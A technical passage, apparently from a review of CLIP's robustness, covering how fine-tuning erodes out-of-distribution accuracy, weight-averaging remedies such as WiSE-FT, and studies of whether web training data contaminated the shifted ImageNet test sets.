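Here h<sub>i</sub><sup>(n)</sup> is entry i of the vector for image n, d is the length of the vector, and μ<sub>n</sub> and σ<sub>n</sub> are the mean and standard deviation of its entries. Because of the fourth power, a few very large entries strongly affect the kurtosis. Entries that follow a bell curve have a kurtosis of 3.

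Many of the robust CLIP models had a kurtosis far above 3, while the non-robust models stayed close to 3. A user who has no shifted test images could therefore treat a high value as a sign of robustness. A low value is less informative, because CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet lost their outlier features but kept some robustness. Training on larger and more varied data may produce both the outlier features and the robustness, but the study did not test this.

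Training on captions seems to help a model represent more concepts without making it more robust. The researchers checked which of 1,197 concepts, such as colours, textures and objects, each model's features could pick out. CLIP models trained on web data encoded many more concepts than supervised models, but so did two of the three versions trained on ImageNet-Captions, which were not robust.

Kempf and colleagues found a more direct link between variety and robustness. When they trained CLIP on more styles, the most important features for photographs, clip art and sketches of the same object overlapped more. Doodles were an exception. One model processed them through neurons that overlapped less with those it used for other styles, so what it had learned about an object from photographs and paintings did not carry over to doodles. It correctly classified 46.2% of doodles from classes it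 had seen as doodles in training, but only 0.7% of doodles from other classes.

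## What training on ImageNet labels does to robustness

If CLIP's robustness comes mainly from varied training data, further training on narrower data might reduce it. Radford and colleagues tested this in 2021 by adapting their best model to ImageNet with a linear probe trained on all of the dataset's labelled training photographs.

ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, a gain that had taken the field's best models about three years. Average accuracy on the seven shifted sets fell slightly. It dropped by 1.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on the sketches, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on ImageNet-R, and barely changed on the two video sets. Only ImageNetV2 improved, from 70.1% to 75.9%.

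ImageNetV2 follows ImageNet's collection procedure, so the probe improved only on images gathered and labelled in the same way as ImageNet's. Some of the gain probably came from learning ImageNet's labelling conventions, which don't help it classify sketches. Radford and colleagues asked whether the gain came mainly from spurious correlations and said they had no confident answer.

Even on ImageNetV2, accuracy improved no more than an ordinary model's would for the same gain on ImageNet. The ImageNetV2 trend line in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* has a slope of 0.92 and an intercept of −0.49 on the logit scale. It predicts 64.2% for zero-shot CLIP and 75.8% for the probe. Effective robustness, the accuracy above this line, fell from 5.9 points to 0.1.

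The image encoder stayed the same, so the whole change came from replacing class vectors made from text with ones learned from photographs. Radford and colleagues also trained probes on 1 to 128 labelled images per class. The 16-image probe matched zero-shot CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet but was less robust. The few-shot probes were still more robust than earlier ImageNet models, but this advantage shrank with more labelled images.

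### Robustness fades during fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning changes the weights in every layer of the network. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* measured effective robustness after every pass through the data, mostly in image classifiers trained without text. Classifiers pre-trained on large datasets reached peak effective robustness partway through fine-tuning, then lost most or all of it. At the end of training, none remained on ImageNetV2, but some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Networks that started from random weights never had much effective robustness.

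These models' accuracy rose on both ImageNet and the shifted set, but their accuracy on the shifted set rose too slowly to stay above the trend line. CLIP's loss of robustness was more serious because its accuracy fell on most of the shifted sets.

The Google researchers also tested a classifier pre-trained on JFT, matching JFT's categories to ImageNet's instead of fine-tuning it. It had as much effective robustness as zero-shot CLIP, though its ImageNet accuracy was about 5 points lower. Training on text is therefore not necessary for this kind of robustness.

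Robust models also make different mistakes from standard ones. The standard ImageNet models in the study all misclassified the same 4.8% of ImageNet's images. A JFT model got 10% of these right when it was most robust, and zero-shot CLIP got about 8%. Fine-tuning made both models' predictions more like those of standard ImageNet models.

The researchers tried several ways to preserve robustness, and none of them worked. They mixed pre-training images into the fine-tuning data to keep the network from forgetting its earlier task. When a ResNet-18 pre-trained on ImageNet was fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 this way, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 63% instead of to 39%, but it was no more robust than without the added images. Using the pre-training categories as labels did not help either. Training on harder examples raised effective robustness but lowered the final accuracy.

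### How fine-tuning distorts features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan et al., 2022) compared linear probing with full fine-tuning on ten distribution shifts, four of them ImageNet variants. Fine-tuning was more accurate than linear probing on images from the training distribution (85% against 83%) but less accurate on shifted ones (59% against 66%).

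A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose each input consists of two numbers, x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>, and the right answer is 3x<sub>1</sub> + 4x<sub>2</sub>. The pre-trained network computes the feature 0.6x<sub>1</sub> + 0.8x<sub>2</sub>, and a final layer multiplies it by a number v. Setting v = 5 gives the right answer for every input, but x<sub>2</sub> is always 0 in the training data.

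A linear probe adjusts only v. To fit the training data, 0.6v must equal 3, so v becomes 5 and the model is right everywhere. Fine-tuning adjusts v and the feature together. Starting from v = 1, gradient descent in very small steps ends with v at about 1.83 and the feature at 1.64x<sub>1</sub> + 0.8x<sub>2</sub>. This also fits the training data, since 1.83 × 1.64 is 3, but for an input with x<sub>1</sub> = 0 and x<sub>2</sub> = 1, the model outputs 1.46 instead of 4. The error arises because training nearly tripled the feature's weight on x<sub>1</sub> but did not change its weight on x<sub>2</sub>, so the weights are no longer in the correct 3:4 ratio.

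Kumar and colleagues prove a more general version for networks with two linear layers. If B holds the weights of the feature layer, X the training inputs and Y the right answers, the gradient of the squared error L is

$$\nabla_B L = 2v\,(XB^{\top}v-Y)^{\top}X$$

The last factor in the gradient is X, the matrix of training inputs, so the gradient is zero in any direction outside the span of those inputs. Features of images unlike the training images change less than features of similar images, while the final layer adapts to the features of the similar images.

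Their remedy is to train a linear probe first and then fine-tune the whole network from there. In the example, fine-tuning would start at v = 5, where the error is already zero, so nothing would change. Across the ten shifts, this method was about 1 point more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on familiar images and 10 points more accurate on shifted ones. The features also moved 10 to 100 times less.

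The theory doesn't cover every case. Ordinary fine-tuning did better than probing on shifted images when the shift was small or the pre-trained features were poor. Distorted features also cannot explain the result of Radford and colleagues' experiment, because the features there were frozen.

### Averaging the weights

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, proposed a simpler remedy called WiSE-FT. They start with the zero-shot model, using the class vectors from the text encoder as its final layer, and fine-tune it on ImageNet in the usual way. They then average each weight before and after fine-tuning:

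$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1$$

Here θ<sub>0</sub> is the list of the zero-shot model's weights, θ<sub>1</sub> is the list after fine-tuning, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The result is a single network, so it takes no more compute to run than either original.

The table gives their results for the best CLIP model with α = 0.5. The last column averages the five shifted sets.

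| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | Shifted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 70.5% | 89.0% | 60.9% | 69.1% | 77.7% | 73.4% |
| Linear probe | 85.2% | 75.8% | 85.3% | 58.7% | 67.2% | 76.1% | 72.6% |
| Full fine-tuning | 86.2% | 76.8% | 79.8% | 57.9% | 63.3% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| WiSE-FT | 86.8% | 79.5% | 89.4% | 64.7% | 71.1% | 79.9% | 76.9% |

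Full fine-tuning lost 12 points on ImageNet-A, even though it started from a good final layer. The averaged model was more accurate than both of the models it combined on every test set. It also outscored the fine-tuned model on six other distribution shifts, with gains ranging from 1.7 points on a re-collected version of CIFAR-10 to 23.2 points on YTBB-Robust. It never lost more than 0.3 points on the reference set.

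Higher accuracy did not restore all of the effective robustness. On the ImageNetV2 line used above, WiSE-FT scores about 1.8 points higher than predicted, compared with 5.8 for this zero-shot model.

Averaging also makes the choice of training settings less risky. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model at two learning rates (the size of each training step). The two models differed by only 0.3 points on ImageNet but by up to 8 points on shifted images, so a developer who looks only at ImageNet accuracy could easily pick the less robust one. With WiSE-FT, the developer mainly has to choose α, and trying a new value requires no retraining. Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 when nothing is known about the target images. Choosing the best α for each test set would give 87.1% on ImageNet, but that requires the test labels.

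### Why the average can beat both models

Averaging the weights of the zero-shot and fine-tuned classifiers can correct mistakes made by each, and the reason is clearest when only the final layer changes. A linear classifier's scores are proportional to its weights, so averaging two classifiers' weights also averages their scores. Suppose the zero-shot classifier scores a sketch of a lemon 9 for "lemon" and 5 for "tennis ball", and the fine-tuned one scores it 6 and 7. The averages are 7.5 and 6. On an ordinary photograph of a lemon, the zero-shot classifier might give 6 for "lemon" and 7 for "orange", and the fine-tuned one 10 and 5. The averages are 8 and 6. The combined classifier is right on both images, while each of the originals is wrong on one.

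Combining the zero-shot and fine-tuned classifiers works only if each is more confident where it is more often right, and Wortsman and colleagues found that this was generally true. They measured confidence as the gap between a classifier's highest and second-highest scores. This gap was larger for the zero-shot classifier on shifted images and larger for the fine-tuned one on ImageNet. When the two disagreed, the combined classifier more often gave the zero-shot answer on every shifted set except ImageNetV2, the one most like ImageNet.

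Averaging all the layers of a network is different, because the output is not proportional to the weights. If two networks start from different random weights, their average is usually no better than an untrained network. Fine-tuning, however, starts from the zero-shot weights and moves a limited distance. Along the straight line between the two sets of weights, Wortsman and colleagues found that

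$$\text{Acc}(\theta_\alpha)\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\,\text{Acc}(\theta_0)+\alpha\,\text{Acc}(\theta_1)$$

The right-hand side is the accuracy of picking one of the two models at random for each image. On ImageNet and all five shifted sets, some value of α also gave higher accuracy than either end of the line.

One conjecture is that the two sets of weights lie on opposite sides of the same valley in the error surface, so weights on a straight line between them have lower error. Nobody has shown this, and Wortsman and colleagues describe the shape of the error surface as an open question.

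Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, measured how much fine-tuning changes the arrangement of a model's image vectors. Their similarity measure is 1 when two models arrange the same images in the same way, apart from rotation and scaling. After fine-tuning, the model's similarity to the zero-shot model was 0.40. Averaging the two models' weights raised it to 0.83, while averaging their image vectors raised it only to 0.67, so weight averaging preserved more of the original arrangement.

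It is unclear how much of WiSE-FT's advantage is robustness in the stricter sense. With ImageNet as the only reference, Shi and colleagues measured an average effective robustness of 8.29 points for WiSE-FT models pre-trained on LAION. With their two-reference method, they measured 4.68 points, nearly all from ImageNet-Sketch (10.2) and ImageNet-R (7.4). For models pre-trained on YFCC, the average was only 1.63. Shi and colleagues drew no firm conclusion, because the method requires a reference set for each model's training data, and it is hard to say what data averaged weights were trained on.

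### Newer models and newer remedies

Plain fine-tuning still reduces robustness in newer models. Morelli and colleagues compared two OpenAI CLIP models with a SigLIP 2 model from 2025. Each cell gives ImageNet accuracy, then average accuracy on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch.

| Model | Zero-shot | Plain fine-tuning | WiSE-FT | SAE-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, mid-sized | 68.3% / 59.5% | 81.3% / 59.1% | 81.7% / 64.4% | 82.9% / 64.6% |
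| CLIP, large | 75.6% / 72.0% | 84.7% / 65.2% | 86.1% / 75.8% | 86.5% / 76.0% |
| SigLIP 2, mid-sized | 78.5% / 71.8% | 82.8% / 60.5% | 84.8% / 72.8% | 85.3% / 73.0% |

Fine-tuning on ImageNet labels raised SigLIP 2's accuracy by 4.3 points on ImageNet but lowered it by 11.3 points on the shifted sets, a much worse tradeoff than for either CLIP model. SigLIP 2 started with higher ImageNet accuracy, so it had less to gain from the labels. WiSE-FT removed the loss, but SigLIP 2 ended up only 1 point more accurate on shifted images than before fine-tuning.

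Morelli and colleagues' own method, SAE-FT, starts by training a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each image vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. It then fine-tunes the model with a penalty for using features that the zero-shot model did not use for the same image. SAE-FT beat WiSE-FT by only about 0.2 points on shifted images. A much simpler penalty on any change to the image vectors reached 64.5% for the mid-sized CLIP model, compared with 64.6% for SAE-FT. Keeping the vectors close to their starting values seems to matter more than the method used to do it.

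The size of the loss depends heavily on the training settings. Three recent papers list a plainly fine-tuned mid-sized CLIP model with 81.3% on ImageNet. Its average on the same four shifted sets is 59.1% in Morelli and colleagues' table, 55.3% in *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2025), and 54.5% in *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026). WiSE-FT's results vary too. It beats the zero-shot model on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A in Morelli and colleagues' results, but is about 2.5 points worse on both in *The Geometry of Robustness*. On images deliberately altered to fool the model, zero-shot CLIP, the fine-tuned model and WiSE-FT all score 0%.

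*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) found that a CLIP model fine-tuned specifically to resist such altered images often did worse than standard CLIP on naturally difficult images, while SigLIP 2 was consistently more robust.

Fine-tuning on ImageNet can also make a model worse at classifying other things. Suzuki and colleagues found that average accuracy on ten datasets not used in the fine-tuning fell from 66.0% to 35.7%. Accuracy fell from 71.0% to 16.0% on flower species and from 64.7% to 10.8% on car models, but only from 89.0% to 80.2% on pets, which overlap heavily with ImageNet's many dog breeds. One likely reason is that plain fine-tuning changes the image encoder but not the text encoder, so image vectors drift away from the vectors of the matching texts.

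DiVE fine-tunes both encoders with CLIP's contrastive loss, using prompts such as "a photo of a dog" as captions. At the same time, it passes 3 million ordinary captioned images through the original and the changing model and penalises differences in how far, and in which direction, each vector moves. If every vector moves by the same amount in the same direction, the distances between them stay the same. DiVE scored 82.5% on ImageNet and averaged 63.2% over five shifted sets, compared with 68.3% and 58.7% for the zero-shot model. Its accuracy on the ten other datasets was 63.7%, 2.3 points below the zero-shot model.

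## Whether the shifted test sets were new to the model

CLIP's web training data could include the images in the shifted test sets, or many others like them. If so, those sets were not new to CLIP.

Researchers distinguish sample contamination from domain contamination. In sample contamination, the training data contain copies or near-copies of test images. In domain contamination, the training data contain images in the same style as the test set, even if none is a copy. A model can recall the answers for copied images from training, while images in the same style only train it on that style. Either can raise a score that people then interpret as robustness.

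### OpenAI's check for copied test images

OpenAI's researchers could have deleted every test image from CLIP's training data before training. They didn't, because they would have had to know in advance every dataset anyone might test the model on. Instead, they estimated afterwards how much the copies of test images in the training data had raised CLIP's scores.

For each of 35 datasets, a program searched the training data for near-duplicates of the test images. The researchers inspected the closest matches by eye and set a similarity threshold for that dataset, which divided the test images into those with a copy in the training data and those without. If r is the share with a copy, the effect of the copies on overall accuracy is

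$$A_{\text{all}}-A_{\text{clean}}=r\,(A_{\text{copied}}-A_{\text{clean}})$$

where A<sub>all</sub> is the accuracy on the whole set, A<sub>copied</sub> the accuracy on images with a copy, and A<sub>clean</sub> the accuracy on the rest.

The median overlap was 2.2% and the average was 3.2%, so copies could not change most scores by much. The largest estimated gain was 0.6 points, on the bird dataset Birdsnap, where 12.1% of the images had copies. By the formula, CLIP was about 5 points more accurate on the copied images than on the others. The largest overlap was 21.5%, on Country211, which tests whether a model can identify the country where a photograph was taken. Its images come from the Flickr collection YFCC, part of which was also in CLIP's training data. The estimated gain there was only 0.2 points, perhaps because the captions of the copied images often did not mention the country.

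The researchers first looked for copies by comparing CLIP's own image vectors. But different soccer balls, or different flowers of one species, had nearly identical vectors, and the comparison missed some resized copies of furry or striped images. So the researchers trained a separate network to match each image with an altered version of itself, using alterations such as cropping, slight rotation, compression and colour changes.

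This detector finds little besides altered copies of a file. It does not count a second photograph of the same object, or another drawing of a goldfish in the same style, as overlap. The researchers also could not check how many copies it missed among 400 million images.

The copied and uncopied images may also differ in difficulty, which weakens the comparison between them. In Kinetics-700, a set of video clips, many of the "copies" were black frames between scenes, and CLIP was about 20 points less accurate on the copied group. Such differences could hide a real benefit from copying. Outsiders cannot repeat the check because OpenAI has not made the training data public, as *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) points out.

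### Near-copies in a public dataset

LAION-400M is public, so researchers can search it. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) looked for near-copies of images from six test sets in LAION-400M and in ImageNet's training set. They counted two images as near-copies if the distance between their CLIP vectors was below 0.05.

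| Test set | Images | With a near-copy in ImageNet's training set | With a near-copy in LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 50,000 | 1,336 | 70 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 18 | 1,553 |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 104 | 297 |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 10 | 5 |
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 10 | 24 |
| ObjectNet (classes shared with ImageNet) | 18,574 | 0 | 0 |

LAION-400M contained near-copies of 3.1% of the sketches and 0.14% of the ImageNet validation images. ImageNet's training set contained near-copies of 0.04% of the sketches and 2.7% of the validation images. Copies therefore slightly raise CLIP's accuracy on sketches and supervised models' accuracy on the validation set, and both effects make CLIP look more robust.

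Neither effect can be large. A small CLIP model trained on LAION-400M scored 49.4% on the sketches. By the formula above, the copied sketches could have raised that score by at most about 1.6 points, even if the model had classified all of them correctly. The counts are approximate because they rely on the kind of vectors that OpenAI's researchers had found unreliable for spotting copies, but they would have to be off by a large factor to change this conclusion.

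### Removing the lookalikes and retraining

Images that merely resemble a test image are far more common than copies. For 98% of the sketches and 88% of the images in ImageNet-R, the most similar training image was in LAION-400M rather than ImageNet. The CLIP model was also more accurate on sketches that resembled images in LAION, classifying 35% correctly when they had no close match and up to 69% when they had a near-identical one.

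This correlation does not show that the similar images cause the high accuracy, since a common object in a typical pose will both have many lookalikes and be easy to recognise. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore removed the lookalikes and trained new models from scratch. They started from LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M with the many duplicates taken out, and added ImageNet's training photographs. For each test image t they found its similarity to the closest ImageNet training image:

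$$c(t)=\max_{x\,\in\,\text{ImageNet}} s(t,x)$$

Here s is the cosine similarity of the two images' vectors. They then deleted every LAION image whose similarity to t was greater than c(t). Suppose the closest ImageNet image to a test sketch of a goldfish has a similarity of 0.6. They would delete every LAION image with a higher similarity to that sketch, whether it is a copy, another goldfish drawing or a cartoon of some other fish. After this, no test image has a closer match in the training data than in ImageNet.

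| LAION images removed | Number removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% | 44.0% |
| Lookalikes of ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% | 44.1% |
| Lookalikes of ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% | 45.1% |
| Lookalikes of all six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% | 44.4% |

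Accuracy on sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. The trend line for supervised ImageNet models predicts about 14% on sketches for a model with 68% on ImageNet. Removing the lookalikes reduced the CLIP model's lead over that line from about 36 points to about 31, so they account for roughly a seventh of its advantage.

The result does not depend on the trend line. When the researchers repeated the experiment without adding ImageNet's photographs, the model scored 61.6% on ImageNet and 43.2% on sketches, while a supervised ResNet-101 scored 77.2% and 27.6%. Copies and close lookalikes do not explain why CLIP recognises so many more sketches than ImageNet models do.

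Much larger changes to the training data did have a big effect. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained a model on only the 100 million LAION images most similar to the six test sets. It averaged 50.7% accuracy over those sets, compared with 51.1% for a model trained on all of LAION-400M and 43.7% for one trained on 100 million images chosen without reference to the tests. A developer who picks training images for their resemblance to benchmark images could therefore gain about 7 points on the benchmarks. Images resembling ImageNet's test sets were not better for every task, since removing them sometimes improved accuracy on handwritten digits and house numbers.

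### Sketches of other objects

The removal rule left many drawings in the training data. It would usually keep a sketch of something outside ImageNet's classes, or a sketch of a goldfish that looked different enough from the test sketches. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged this and did not claim to have measured accuracy on a truly unseen kind of image. They said this would require a program that recognised sketches almost perfectly, and they saw no clear way to define a sketch, given doubtful cases such as tattoos and small drawings on photographed objects.

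The same five researchers and two colleagues built such a program for *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They counted a picture as a photograph if it keeps fine texture and as a rendition if its texture is flat or simplified. Collages, pictures of text and tattoos on a clearly visible hand went into a third group, "ambiguous". One annotator sorted 19,000 LAION images this way, and the researchers trained style classifiers on 13,000 of them.

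They set the classifiers' confidence thresholds high, so that about 98% of the labels assigned in a validation sample were correct. At these thresholds, at least 7.9% of LAION-200M consisted of renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. After the 2023 removal of lookalikes of images in all six test sets, the share was still at least 6.4%, or about 12 million images, so roughly three quarters of the clear renditions remained. With ordinary thresholds, the estimate for the remaining data is 11.8%.

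### Training on photographs only

The researchers then collected the 57 million LAION images that the classifier scored as most likely to be photographs and trained CLIP on those alone. For comparison, they also trained CLIP on 57 million images drawn at random from LAION-200M, and on mixtures in which renditions replaced some of the photographs.

They also cleaned the test sets, which were less uniform than their names suggest. In a hand-checked sample of 1,000 ImageNet-R images, 859 were renditions, 22 were photographs and 119 were ambiguous. Cleaning reduced ImageNet-R from 30,000 images to 15,847. Besides the ImageNet variants, they tested on DomainNet, which has photographs, paintings, clip art, infographics, sketches and quick doodles in 345 classes.

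The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned sets, five of photographs and seven of renditions.

| Training images (57 million in each case) | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Photographs, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

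The model trained only on photographs was less than half as accurate on renditions as the model trained on a random sample, and slightly more accurate on photographs. It scored 17.8% on renditions in the cleaned test sets and 22.0% in the uncleaned ones. The difference probably comes from stray photographs in the uncleaned sets, which are easier for a model that has seen only photographs.

The mixtures show that the photographs-only model did poorly on renditions because it lacked them in training, not because its photographs were too narrow a selection. The style classifier recognised fewer than half of the photographs in a test sample at its strict threshold, so the 57 million images may be unusually plain, which might by itself make a model worse at unusual pictures. But the mixtures use the same pool of photographs, and replacing 13 million of them with renditions more than doubled accuracy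 on renditions.

It still did far better than chance, which is about 0.3% with 345 classes. A model that started with more photographs also needed fewer added renditions to reach a given accuracy on drawings. The paper concludes that CLIP generalises to renditions a little, but much less than researchers had assumed. Its abstract says that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization" (OOD means out-of-domain).

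### Why the two experiments point in different directions

The sequel's measurements are compatible with those of the 2023 study, although the sequel presents its result as a direct challenge to that study. The two studies use different definitions of an image outside the training data.

In the 2023 experiment, a test image counted as new if its closest match in the training data was no closer than its closest match in ImageNet. This makes the comparison with a supervised ImageNet model fair in one respect, but it doesn't account for how many other images are only slightly less similar. Mayilvahanan and colleagues counted these as well. After the closest matches were removed, the LAION data used to retrain CLIP still contained 8.9 million images whose similarity to a test sketch in ImageNet-Sketch was more than 90% of the cut-off. That is almost 70 times as many as the 131,000 in ImageNet's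 training set.

In the photographs-only experiment, a test image counted as new if the training data contained no images of its style. By this definition, a sketch of a goldfish is not new to a model trained on sketches of teapots, even if its training data included no drawings of fish.

Both definitions are reasonable, but they suit different questions. The 2023 result shows that CLIP mostly did not memorise the benchmarks. The photographs-only result is a better guide to how CLIP would handle a style missing from the web, such as the output of a new kind of scanner. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* defends the stricter definition by pointing out that people understand abstract drawings easily. But adults have seen drawings all their lives, so their skill does not show that they could read a style they had never seen.

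OpenAI's researchers had already described CLIP's approach in similar terms in 2021, as an attempt to avoid the problem of unfamiliar data by training on so much variety that all data will be "effectively in-distribution". They called this a naive assumption, but it largely holds for renditions because they are common on the web.

### Recognising known objects in a known style

Compositional generalisation could explain both results. A model may learn what sketches look like from sketches of some objects, learn what goldfish look like from photographs, and combine the two when given a sketch of a goldfish. Kempf and colleagues tested this in the experiments that mixed styles with ImageNet-Captions, by adding sketches of some objects and testing on sketches of others.

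| Training images | Accuracy on sketches of the held-out classes |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of some other classes on the answer list | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of objects not on the answer list | 36.9% |
| Photographs and all styles, including sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

Training on sketches of unrelated objects closed about half of the accuracy gap between a model that had seen no sketches and one that had seen sketches of the tested classes. Training on sketches of other classes on the answer list slightly lowered accuracy. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the model then learned a shortcut of labeling every sketch as one of the classes it had seen sketched, which is wrong for all the tested classes.

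They say this probably explains the 2023 result, though other factors need ruling out. On their account, the LAION model lost little accuracy because its training data lost only the close lookalikes and kept sketches of many other things, much as in the fourth row of the table. The match with that row is imperfect, because the 2023 rule deleted lookalikes and not whole classes, so some sketches of the tested objects probably remained.

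### How far the photographs-only result reaches

The sequel used only one small CLIP design, with an image encoder of about 88 million parameters. It argues that a larger network would show the same pattern, because Fang and colleagues found that a model's training data affects its robustness far more than its design does. That is reasonable, but nobody has tested it with images sorted by style.

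The size of the training set is a more serious limitation. OpenAI's CLIP was trained on seven times as many images as the photographs-only model, and some recent models on more than a hundred times as many. The researchers trained on 4 million to 57 million images. At every size, the photographs-only model was roughly 0.4 times as accurate on most rendition sets as a model trained on a random sample. A gap that stays constant over a fourteenfold increase probably does not disappear at ten times the size, but the experiment cannot rule that out. Kempf and colleagues used even smaller datasets, of 0.5 to 10 million images, and say they could not afford larger ones.

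Both sets of experiments changed only the style of the pictures. On the photographic shifted sets (ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet), the photographs-only model had the same effective robustness as models trained on all kinds of LAION images, so domain contamination by drawings explains none of CLIP's advantage there. Web photographs might include many odd angles and cluttered rooms, which would be another kind of domain contamination, but a classifier for "photographs like those in ObjectNet" would be much harder to define than one for drawings.

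The style classifier also makes mistakes. In a test sample, about 5% of the images it called photographs were something else. At that rate, nearly 3 million of the 57 million training images would not be clear photographs, though many would be ambiguous pictures rather than drawings. Such errors can only have helped the model on renditions, so the measured drop is, if anything, too small. Two more annotators relabelled the 3,000 test images, and the majority vote matched the original labels 93% of the time.

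A possible bias in the choice of objects is harder to judge, because the researchers did not check whether the photographs and the renditions show the same things. Accuracy on a class depends on how often it appears in training. If LAION's drawings favour the animals and household objects in the test sets, part of the gain from adding renditions would come from seeing those objects more often and not from learning the style. The researchers also ran no experiment to separate the effect of the ambiguous images, which make up 64% of LAION-200M at the strict thresholds, from that of the clear renditions.

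No published study appears to have repeated the photographs-only training at a larger scale. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) supports the conclusion indirectly. It argues that CLIP has probably seen most of the styles in existing tests, so tests of how well it handles new ones should be harder. It also ranked datasets by their distance from ImageNet and found that CLIP, once fine-tuned on ImageNet, did worse on the more distant ones. This would be expected if CLIP's skill depends on the images it has seen most recently. But the experiment did not control what CLIP saw before fine-tuning, so it cannot separate the effect of contamination from the ordinary damage from fine-tuning.

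### Images newer than the training data

Another way to avoid contamination is to test a model on images that appeared after its training data ended. Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues (2023) did this in *TiC-CLIP* with 12.7 billion image-text pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They used monthly snapshots from 2014 to 2022 and dated each pair by the first one in which it appeared.

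They built two kinds of test from these dated pairs. In the retrieval test, the model must match an image to its text, or a text to its image, within a batch from one year. In the classification test, it must sort images into ImageNet's classes. The labels come from captions that name exactly one ImageNet class and resemble that class's dictionary definition. They did not use CLIP to filter these images, which avoids favouring pictures that CLIP already handles well.

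OpenAI's models, whose training data end in 2020, were about 8% less accurate than OpenCLIP models with more recent data on retrieval tests with data from 2021 and 2022. The gap was wider for captions that mention COVID-19. But on the usual shifted versions of ImageNet, OpenAI's models looked slightly more robust than OpenCLIP's, so those tests did not reveal the weakness on newer data.

The OpenCLIP models' training data also came from Common Crawl, so it could have included the test pairs and given the models an unfair advantage. Garg and colleagues therefore trained new models on data with the test pairs removed, and these showed the same trend.

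The loss on ImageNet's classes averaged only about 1%, but it was about 4% for motor vehicles, whose appearance changes faster than that of most objects.

The researchers also trained models year by year, from 2016 to 2022, and tested each on images from every year. With the largest dataset, one series of models averaged 58.5% on images from years before each model's training data ended, 56.7% on images from the final year, and 54.3% on images from later years. For motor vehicles, the averages were 70.2%, 67.4% and 63.8%. Part of this decline comes from the averaging rather than the age of the images. The models with the least training are tested on the most later years, so they weigh most heavily in the last average.

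These results agree with the 2023 retraining study. CLIP loses little accuracy on photographs it cannot have memorized, as long as they show familiar things. However, a recent date does not guarantee that a picture is unfamiliar, because someone may have posted an old photograph on a new page, and most teapots looked the same in 2022 as in 2015. CLIP loses more accuracy when the typical objects in a class have changed. In the class "mask", for example, pictures of masquerade masks gave way to pictures of surgical and protective ones.

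## Failures that the standard ImageNet variants do not show

The shifted test sets were built mostly to find weaknesses in networks trained on ImageNet. A model trained on captioned web images may have different weaknesses, which these sets could easily miss.

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenAI's CLIP models with supervised ImageNet models of the same design. With a ResNet-101 as the image encoder, CLIP scored 29.4% on ImageNet-A and the supervised model 2.7%. With a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into square patches, CLIP scored 49.4% and the supervised model 50.6%. Much of CLIP's lead with the ResNet-101 probably came from the supervised network repeating ResNet-50's mistakes, because ImageNet-A consists of images that ResNet-50 misclassified. The supervised transformer was 17 points more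 accurate than CLIP on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so CLIP still did better on ImageNet-A than its ImageNet accuracy predicts.

### Animals against unusual backgrounds

*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced CounterAnimal, a dataset built around CLIP's weaknesses. The researchers searched iNaturalist, a website where people share pictures of wildlife, for animals from ImageNet's class list and collected the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each. They deleted pictures with wrong labels, damaged pixels, several kinds of animal, or an animal that was mostly hidden or too small. They then labelled each background by hand as one of 14 types, such as snow, grass or sky.

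Next, a small CLIP model trained on LAION-400M assigned every photograph one of ImageNet's 1,000 class names. The researchers kept an animal only if accuracy differed by more than 5 percentage points between backgrounds. For each animal, photographs with the highest-accuracy background formed the "easy" group, and those with the lowest-accuracy background formed the "hard" group. The final set has 45 classes, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. The drop in accuracy from easy to hard measures background reliance.

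| Class | Easy background | Accuracy | Hard background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice bear (polar bear) | Snow | 97.6% | Grass | 70.9% |
| Black swan | Water | 93.6% | Earth | 68.9% |
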